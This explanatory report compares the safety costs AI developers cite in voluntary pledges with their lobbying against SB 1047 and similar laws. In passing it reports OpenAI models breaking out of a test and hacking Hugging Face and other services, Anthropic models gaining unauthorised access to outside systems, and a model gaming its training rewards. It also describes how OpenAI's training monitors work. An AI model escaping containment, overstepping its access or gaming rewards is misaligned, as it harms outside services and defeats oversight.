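# What AI developers say safety costs, in voluntary pledges and in lobbying against regulation

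## The pledges, the bills and the kinds of cost

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have made voluntary pledges, which are public promises to take safety measures that no law requires. Legislators in California and the European Union have passed bills to make some of those measures compulsory. Companies and the trade groups that lobby for them have discussed the cost of safety in relation to both the pledges and the bills, but not always in the same way.

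On 6 September 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other business groups wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, asking him to veto SB 1047, a state bill on the most expensive AI models. They told him that many of their members supported the White House voluntary commitments, a set of safety pledges from the year before, and warned of "high compliance costs" from the bill. The coalition had made both points together in August in a flyer addressed to state legislators, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024). Neither document includes a figure for what the bill would cost a developer or what the pledges had cost.

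This may be hypocrisy, but both statements could also be true. A company can find a pledge cheap and a law expensive if the law requires more or carries fines. To tell which is the case, we need to compare what the pledge and the law require, and be careful about what "cost" means.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the first large set of pledges at the White House on 21 July 2023. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Eight more joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

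The text they agreed to, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight promises. The companies would:

- test models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find dangerous behaviour;
- work toward sharing information about risks with governments and with each other;
- invest in security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want to copy;
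- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what each major model can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

The last of these is hardly a safety expense, since it describes products the companies wanted to build anyway. The others cost something, but the text gives no amounts. A company that promised to "invest" in security could meet that commitment by spending almost any amount.

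Two limits affect how much the pledge cost the companies. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so those promises did not cover existing products. The companies also intended the promises to last until regulation covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House described the pledge as a first step toward binding rules.

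The second set of pledges came from a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including all seven of the original White House companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. The signatories repeated most of the White House pledges and also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold.

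The Seoul text, archived in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what a framework must contain. The developer first assesses a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. A threshold might be a model's ability to give an amateur real help toward a biological weapon. The developer then explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold, and what it will do if the model reaches it anyway. If no safeguard is enough, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

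Signatories also promised "sufficient resources" for all this, again without giving an amount. The promise to hold a model back may be the most expensive in either pledge, but it is also the one companies could expect to act on least often, because it applies only when every safeguard has failed.

### What the laws ask for

The California Legislature passed the final version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, in late August 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to some costly modifications of those models. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical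 harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

The bill would also have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance, and report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought damages plus a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

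No existing model was large enough to fall under these rules when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) examined an earlier version of the bill in June. The committee estimated that the most advanced models were at roughly a tenth of the computing threshold. Any cost would have come from the next generation of models, so it was hard to estimate.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly to the threshold, which selected models by size and expense. He thought it could miss small but dangerous models and would hold large ones to strict standards even for routine work. He agreed that developers should have safety protocols and that California need not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention compliance costs, and his closest remark was about curtailing innovation.

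The EU AI Act places duties on a wider range of developers. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission, and its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of such a model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with exemptions for open-source models. Models with "systemic risk" carry extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the SB 1047 figure, though the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes that threshold as under review.

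Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the EU's AI Office, evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, according to a guide by the law firm Steptoe. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter commits them to adopt a safety framework much like the one in the Seoul pledge and to send the AI Office a safety report before each model goes on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Steptoe said the AI Office could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026.

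After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, drew on their report for a narrower California bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, a press release from Wiener's office shortly before the signing, summarises the duties. The largest AI companies must publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Employees who reveal serious dangers get legal protection. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations, but the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. The press release lists no equivalent of SB 1047's annual outside audit or shutdown capability.

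### Four things that "cost" can mean

A cost claim is any statement about what a safety measure or a law costs, whether or not it includes a figure. Such claims mix at least four kinds of cost, and the size of each depends on different facts.

Direct cost is the money a developer spends on staff, computing power and outside fees to carry out a safety measure. Under SB 1047, this would have included the auditor's bill, staff time spent on the safety protocol and computing power for tests. A company can add up most of these from its own accounts, so direct cost is the easiest kind to quantify and the easiest for an outsider to ask about.

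Opportunity cost is what the developer gives up by spending on safety. Computing power that runs safety tests cannot serve customers at the same time, and a model held back three months for an evaluation earns nothing in that time. The cost of the Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model is almost entirely opportunity cost. It doesn't appear on any invoice, and estimating it means guessing what the model would have earned.

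Expected liability is the probability of a fine or lawsuit multiplied by its size. For a model whose training used $100 million of computing power, SB 1047 capped the penalty at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. If the developer saw a 1% chance of the first penalty in a given year, its expected cost would be at most $100,000. At a 20% chance, it would be up to $2 million under the same bill. Damages make the total even less certain because the bill did not cap them. In Europe, a company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million.

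Neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul pledge has a penalty clause. A developer could therefore regard the same test as cheap under a pledge but expensive under a law, because the law could penalize the developer for doing it badly. This is a serious argument in the companies' favor, although its weight depends on how likely they thought the penalties were.

Wider economic costs fall on people other than the developer. They include startups that never form because they cannot build on a large model, companies that move to another state, and the tax revenue lost when they leave. A prediction about these costs cannot contradict a company's statement about its own safety budget, because the two concern different people's money.

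### Baseline and extra cost

Each kind of cost also needs a baseline, which is what a developer already does, or would do, without the law. The extra cost is what the law adds. If a developer already spends $10 million a year on safety testing and a law requires testing that costs $12 million a year, the extra cost is $2 million a year.

Supporters of SB 1047 relied on this distinction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments resembled procedures that developers "already claim to implement". In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Kohler and Klaus (2024) report the same argument from supporters, who saw the bill as a formal version of the White House and Seoul pledges. Kohler and Klaus extend the point to liability,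 since American tort law, the court-made rules on compensation for harm, already requires developers to take reasonable care. On that view, only the added risk of penalties and lawsuits counts as an extra cost of the bill.

The argument holds better for some parts of the bill than for others. Testing for weapons risks, protecting model weights, publishing a safety policy and the ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous all have close counterparts in the pledges. The yearly independent audit, the signed statement to the Attorney General and the 72-hour deadline have no close counterparts, so a developer that had kept every promise would still have had to pay for them. The coalition also feared liability for what outsiders might do with a modified copy of a model, and the pledges contain nothing like that.

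The word "claim" in the committee's analysis also matters, because the baseline is what a company actually does, and a pledge is only evidence of that. If a developer promised thorough testing but did little, a law requiring the testing would be expensive for it, because it would have to start paying for what it had promised. A high extra cost would then be a sign of a broken pledge. A developer that had already done the testing could truthfully report a low extra cost.

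### Who hears the claims

Companies make claims about the cost of safety to four audiences. The first is the public and the companies' own employees, who want to know whether a developer takes danger seriously. Some employees have doubts. In June 2024, a group of current and former staff at frontier companies warned in an open letter that their employers had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the letter at the start of its analysis. The second audience is legislators, who have to weigh the burden of a rule against the protection it gives.

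The third audience, customers and investors, cares about how safety affects the product and its price. The signatories of the White House commitments addressed this audience when they agreed that robust red-teaming is essential to building successful products. The fourth audience is rivals. A developer that alone spends heavily on safety may fall behind one that does not, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener appealed to that worry when it presented SB 53 as a way to turn the voluntary commitments into a level playing field.

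## What developers say safety costs when they make pledges

The White House and Seoul pledges gave no amounts, but developers have disclosed some of their safety costs in posts, essays and letters. Most of these disclosures come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear to have published a comparable figure.

Developers usually state the cost of safety as a share of computing power, or "compute", the processing time on specialised chips that they need to train models and run them for customers. A few statements give the cost in engineers or weeks of delay, and none gives it in money.

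### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known figure predates both pledges. On 5 July 2023, sixteen days before the White House event, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

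OpenAI promised a fixed amount of computing power for superintelligence alignment, equal to a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's announcement did not give the total. The company had until July 2027 to use the computing power and set no amount for any single year. It expected "many teams" to contribute to the alignment work, and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing safety work on models like ChatGPT.

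The fixed quantity was easy to miss. Leike didn't mention it in his remark, and the South China Morning Post ran a headline about a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. When a company is buying chips quickly, a fixed quantity of compute soon becomes a smaller share of its total.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing work by July 2023. The promise then commits 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI uses them evenly. Suppose also that the company uses 25 units in total in the first year and triples its use every year after that.

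| Year | Total compute used | Promised to alignment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 75 | 5 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 225 | 5 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 675 | 5 | 0.7% |
| All four | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

In this example, OpenAI keeps its promise in full by using 2% of its computing power on the problem. Someone who read the promise as a fifth of everything would have expected 200 units instead of 20. Even if OpenAI used one unit in each of the first three years and saved 17 for the last, the share in the last year would be only about 2.5%.

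The tripling is hypothetical, but OpenAI's purchases have grown enormously. In *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren*, US Senator Elizabeth Warren lists agreements to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia, $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. These deals run over several years, and an outsider can't work out the real share without knowing the 2023 quantity.

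### What became of the promise

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had announced that they were leaving. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

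One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. If OpenAI meant the last of these, it could have given the team very little by May 2024 without breaking the literal terms of its pledge. So Kahn's report is strong evidence about what the team received in its first ten months, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had already broken a promise that ran until 2027.

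Still, late spending was poorly suited to OpenAI's goal of solving the core technical problems within the same four years, because researchers can't leave most of their experiments until the last year. A source told Kahn that the shortage had already held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment of 20% of its "computing resources" to research on AI safety. This description, in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI*, was broader than the one in the 2023 announcement. The senators wanted OpenAI to state the percentage it was actually using for this research only if it did not plan to honour the commitment. OpenAI replied on 31 July that it would honour it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024).

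OpenAI replied that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. It gives much less support for broadening the commitment from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. This broader reading could reduce how much the promise adds to OpenAI's existing spending, because safety work the company was already doing on its current products could count toward the 20%.

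Chief executive Sam Altman then restated the promise on social media on 1 August. In the post, which NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* reproduces, he described a commitment of "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company. He left out "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger than the original, although it had become easier to meet.

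The most specific figure for what the team received came almost two years later, in an investigation of Altman that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in the New Yorker in April 2026 (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). According to a summary by Tech Brew, they reported that the Superalignment team got about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

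The size of the shortfall depends on what the percentage is a share of. If it is a share of the July 2023 quantity, the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of the promised amount. If it is a share of everything OpenAI was using at the time, and that total had doubled since July 2023, then 2% would equal 4% of the July 2023 quantity. Older chips also do less work per hour than new ones, so counting chips or hours would overstate the team's real allocation.

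On either reading, the figure is consistent with Kahn's sources, who said the team fell far short of 20%. It doesn't show whether OpenAI as a whole will have spent the promised amount by July 2027. Only OpenAI has the accounts needed to determine that, and the answer depends on which work it counts as safety.

### What safeguards cost to run

Anthropic told California in 2024 that its own safety policy was "a reasonable burden". *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by chief executive Dario Amodei, puts a number on the cost of one part of that policy, the company's classifiers. These are automated filters that detect and block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic introduced them in mid-2025, when its tests led it to release the model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections set out in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

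Amodei writes that in some models the classifiers are "close to 5% of total inference costs", and that they cut into Anthropic's margins. Inference means running a finished model rather than training it, so this cost rises with every customer the company gains. If a developer earned $200 for every $100 it spent on inference, and $5 of that $100 paid for classifiers, removing them would raise its margin on those sales from 50% to 52.5%. Amodei worries that companies will remove their classifiers, since nothing requires them to keep them and some have never had any.

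*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives a figure for a different safeguard, OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

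OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work being monitored, with large differences between kinds of work. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, is accurate, but readers could easily take the 20% as a share of all OpenAI's computing power. If the monitored work used a quarter of the company's compute, the monitoring would use the equivalent of 5% of the total. The 20% estimate is also unrelated to the 20% figure from 2023.

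OpenAI later extended the monitoring to customers who use its GPT-6 Astra model with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In the model's system card, a published report on its testing and safeguards, OpenAI said this had a "significant compute cost" but gave no number.

Safeguards can also make the product worse. OpenAI warned customers in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computers against attack. It expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted. Again, it did not estimate how often the checks would interrupt people or how much business it might lose.

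In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they divide their compute, and gave the company's own numbers as an example. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is the company's own estimate for a single week, which may not be typical.

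| Statement | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by that date, spent over four years |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Close to 5%, in some models | Cost of running the models |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | About 6% | Research and development compute in one week of July |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Roughly 20% | Inference compute being monitored |

These percentages can't be used to rank the two companies, because 6% of a large developer's research compute could be more than 20% of a smaller rival's. Anthropic's 5% and 6% can't be added together either, because they are shares of different budgets. The first entry is a promise, but the other three describe spending that had already begun, so the companies could in principle check them against their records or let an auditor do so.

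### Staff, pauses and delay

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work and described some of the consequences.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The two-week pause is a measurable delay, but "great cost" doesn't specify the kind of cost or the amount.

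The company also found early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, and on 7 August it restricted work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the restrictions could delay any future release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but did not say by how many days.

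A developer loses less from a pause if it can use the chips for other work, as OpenAI could in this case. In the week after the restrictions, the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

From those percentages, a rough estimate of the net loss is a little over 2%. If Astra-class models had 100 units before the restrictions, they lost about 59. Other models gained about 50, a rise of 17.2%, so they must have started with around 290. The total therefore fell by about 9 units out of 390. The estimate covers one week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. It excludes July, when OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that training relied on and training compute fell sharply.

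So in August, OpenAI mostly lost time on its best model rather than the use of its chips. The delay could still be expensive if a rival released a better model first, but OpenAI gave no estimate of that cost.

Constantin reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described several partial pauses. After its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests, the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train. The two accounts are compatible if Constantin was referring to a general halt in training.

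The same post contains Anthropic's clearest figure for staff. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. This was not a cost of the summer's incidents, because the effort began in early April and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Anthropic did not say how long each engineer was away, but if all 150 spent two and a half months on it, the total would be about 31 engineer-years. The company did not estimate the further opportunity cost of the features they would otherwise have built.

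Anthropic also described two smaller delays from before the incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and returned them to use only after repairs. Much of this was also ordinary quality control, since cheating on training tasks makes a model both less useful as a product and more dangerous. Anthropic did not separate what it spent for safety from what it would have spent anyway.

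Anthropic announced the longest delay with a stated length. On 30 November, Amodei said the company would postpone pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were still moving.

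Amodei attributed the six-week delay to a higher standard of safety for the next model, not to any incident. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control, but Axios reported that it rolled back that promise in February 2026. Less than six weeks of progress was lost, because smaller research projects continued. Amodei expected them to make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it.

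## What companies and trade groups said SB 1047 would cost

OpenAI and Anthropic measured what their own safety work required in computing power, staff and weeks of delay. In 2024, both companies, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several trade coalitions sent letters that discussed the cost of SB 1047, but none estimated what a developer would spend to comply.

The bill changed while companies and trade groups were writing letters about it. Until mid-August, it would have created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and made developers certify their safety work under penalty of perjury. An Assembly committee then passed it with amendments to make it more palatable to Silicon Valley, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The date of each letter matters because a complaint that was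 fair in July could be out of date by September.

### The opponents' letters

Trade groups objected first. On 11 March, Chamber of Progress (2024), a tech industry association, told state senators that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation. It made a longer case on its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. In May, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and nine other business groups wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Eight of the ten also signed the veto request that the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent to Newsom in September.

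Meta sent a letter in June, and Google had sent one by mid-August. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quotes both. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Senator Wiener a 14-page reply to his defence of the bill. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August. Later that month, NetChoice (2024), another tech trade group, joined seven other organisations in asking Newsom to veto the bill.

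| Sender | What it warned of | Kind of cost | Who would bear it | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIIA coalition, May | Vague rules, high compliance costs, harsh penalties | Direct cost, liability | Developers | "Many millions" in penalties |
| Same letter | State spending and lost tax revenue | Wider economic | California | "Tens of millions of dollars" |
| Meta, June | Tests without agreed benchmarks, liability for open models | Direct cost, liability | Developers of open models, small firms | None reported |
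| Google, by mid-August | California becoming a bad place to develop AI | Wider economic | California | None reported |
| Andreessen Horowitz, August | Lawyers, audits, penalties, companies leaving | Direct cost, liability, wider economic | Startups, California | Only the bill's own penalty rates |
| OpenAI, August | Slower innovation, departing engineers | Wider economic | California, the US | None |
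| NetChoice coalition, August | Compliance costs, uncertainty about which models count | Direct cost, wider economic | Developers, California | None |
| Chamber of Progress campaign page | Early spending on compliance and monitoring, lost tax revenue | Direct cost, wider economic | New developers, California | None |
| California Chamber of Commerce coalition, September | High compliance costs, liability, customer checks | Direct cost, liability, wider economic | Developers, cloud companies, California | "Tens of millions of dollars" in state revenue |

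These letters contain almost nothing about opportunity cost to the developer. OpenAI did not tell Wiener, for example, that safety tests would tie up its chips or delay a launch by a specific number of weeks.

The trade groups also spoke for companies that said little in public. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill or belonged to groups that did. Transformer added that a member does not necessarily support everything its trade group says, so a group's claim is poor evidence of what any one developer believed.

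### Why compliance would be expensive

In May, the SIIA coalition warned of high compliance costs, saying the bill created "significant regulatory uncertainty". Developers would have had to leave a "reasonable margin for safety" and follow industry best practices, and the coalition complained that neither term had a settled meaning. A company that doesn't know how much testing is enough may do more than it needs to and pay lawyers to document all of it.

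This argument works even if the tests are cheap, because a court or an official may later decide that the developer didn't test enough.

Meta similarly told Wiener that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing in the bill, and that he was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. By then Meta had promised safety testing in the White House and Seoul pledges. The lack of benchmarks made those promises hard to carry out too, but Meta could keep them using whatever methods it had.

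Meta may also have had less of the required safety work in place than its rivals. In July, Anthropic listed as examples of published safety frameworks its own and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company called Magic. In August it wrote that some companies still had none. If Meta was one of them, the bill's requirement for a written safety protocol would have cost it more than it would have cost a company that already had one.

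Andreessen Horowitz gave the fullest list of compliance work. It said developers would need cybersecurity protections, a protocol with detailed testing procedures, annual reviews and an outside auditor. They would also have to certify the risks of their models. The firm thought startups would need expensive outside lawyers for this, while large companies already had "armies" of lawyers. It did not put a price on any of these items.

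The bill's threshold weakens this argument. The bill covered a model only if its developer had spent more than $100 million training it, so $1 million in legal costs would add less than 1% to the cost of the model. Andreessen Horowitz replied that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million. As evidence, it said that many of them had raised more than that from investors, but startups may spend that money on things other than training a single model. It also cited an article about OpenAI's losses to show that well-funded startups have little money left for lawyers.

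The firm also claimed that at least three existing models, GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, already exceeded a lower threshold in the bill. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning, or further training, of models the bill covered. All three were large models that their makers had trained from scratch, so they were not evidence that the clause would apply to startups.

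It was right that the bill would cover more models over time. It cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. By its account, the three models it named had already passed 3 × 10^25 operations, so the bill's main threshold of 10^26 was at most about 3.3 times as high. The Assembly committee had estimated in June that the gap was a factor of ten. At the cited rate, developers would reach the threshold in about ten months or less. The first to do so would probably be the largest developers, since they have the most computing power.

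Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger case on modified models. The version of the bill it reviewed set no minimum cost for some modifications, so a startup that adapted someone else's large model might have had its own duties under the bill. Anthropic had raised the same problem in July and asked for a minimum of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The final bill covered only costly modifications, which removed much of this burden from small companies.

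In late August, after the amendments, the NetChoice coalition still warned of "burdensome compliance costs". As an example, it cited the $100 million threshold, which depended on the average market price of cloud computing. The coalition argued that nobody could work out a reliable average because large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts. This would have been a problem for a developer spending around $100 million on a model, but not for one spending $500 million.

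### Liability for what other people do

The California Chamber of Commerce's most developed complaint was about liability. It told Newsom that the bill imposed "untenable liability risks" on developers for harm that others caused with their models. It compared a developer to an engine designer who has to guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car with the engine.

The word "guarantee" overstated the duty. The earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* pointed out. The amended bill required "reasonable care". The Chamber had a better argument about how a developer would meet that standard. If a company can never rule out that someone will use its model to help build a biological weapon, it may not know whether releasing the model is ever reasonable. Courts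 would have had to decide that, and a cautious company would have planned for an unfavourable ruling.

In a joint letter on 30 August, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) also argued that the threat of liability can make developers ensure safety only if standards exist for measuring a model's risks, and that no such standards existed (SIIA and CTA, 2024).

Anthropic had disagreed with the engine comparison in its July letter, before the Chamber presented the comparison to Newsom. Anthropic accepted that a laptop maker is not to blame when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

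Anthropic's argument is convincing for a model that runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and block some requests. It is weaker for an open model, because anyone can download and retrain the weights. The Chamber gave the example of an outsider who trains a model on weapons data that the original developer never used.

According to The Markup, Meta argued that fear of liability would discourage developers from releasing models openly, as Meta does with Llama. The same clause could therefore have cost Meta much more than Anthropic.

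The letters contained figures for only one of a developer's costs, the penalties, and those figures came from the bill. When the SIIA coalition wrote in May, the 10% and 30% rates applied to a model's development cost, excluding labour. By August, they applied only to the cost of computing power.

A court order could have cost a developer more than a fine. At the start of August, the bill let the Attorney General ask a court to order a model shut down or deleted. Deleting a $100 million model would have cost its developer ten times the largest fine for a first violation, not counting lost sales. Anthropic called deletion "an extreme remedy" and proposed that developers instead keep a minimal number of copies under strict security.

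### Slower innovation and departing engineers

In its letter, OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would threaten the growth of California's AI industry, slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. It did not mention compliance costs or liability. It mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because they affect national security and because states have less expertise.

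OpenAI also told Wiener that its voluntary commitments to the Biden administration had "reinforced our existing practices". If OpenAI was already doing much of what it promised, a law that required the same practices would have added little to its spending on staff and computing power. OpenAI didn't say whether it thought this was true of SB 1047.

OpenAI relied on Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, for its claim that companies would leave the state. In a letter of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. She gave the example of Meta, which had decided not to release its advanced multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, in Europe. Andreessen Horowitz had used the same example five days earlier, along with a similar decision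 by Apple. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also cited Lofgren's letter.

Several letters therefore relied on the same few decisions, including one by Meta, which was campaigning against the bill. The example is also better evidence that companies withhold products than that they move their offices and engineers.

Andreessen Horowitz also cited statistics on relocation. California ranked ninth among US states for new tech businesses in 2023, and both San Francisco and San Jose lost tech jobs between 2022 and 2023. But these figures predate SB 1047's introduction and do not separate the effect of regulation from that of rents, taxes or industry-wide layoffs.

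Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported. He said the bill would apply to any company that did business in the state, wherever it was based, so leaving would not exempt it. He also said tech companies had predicted an exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law, and that it never happened.

Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, found nothing in the bill that limited the duties to companies doing business in California. It concluded that courts would apply them only inside the state, so a developer could avoid them by moving out. Even if Wiener was right about the law, his reply dealt only with relocation. A company could still have kept a model out of California, although it would have lost its customers there.

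The only dollar figure for wider economic costs changed in meaning over the summer. In May, the SIIA coalition wrote that the bill would cost the state "tens of millions of dollars". The coalition mentioned the expense of setting up the Frontier Model Division and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, and added the possible loss of tax revenue from the AI industry.

By September, the amendments had abolished the division and, according to the NetChoice coalition, reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study. The California Chamber of Commerce still told Newsom the cost would be tens of millions of dollars, but now attributed it to future tax revenue alone. It did not explain how it arrived at the number. Both letters described a cost to the state, so neither figure measures what a developer would have paid.

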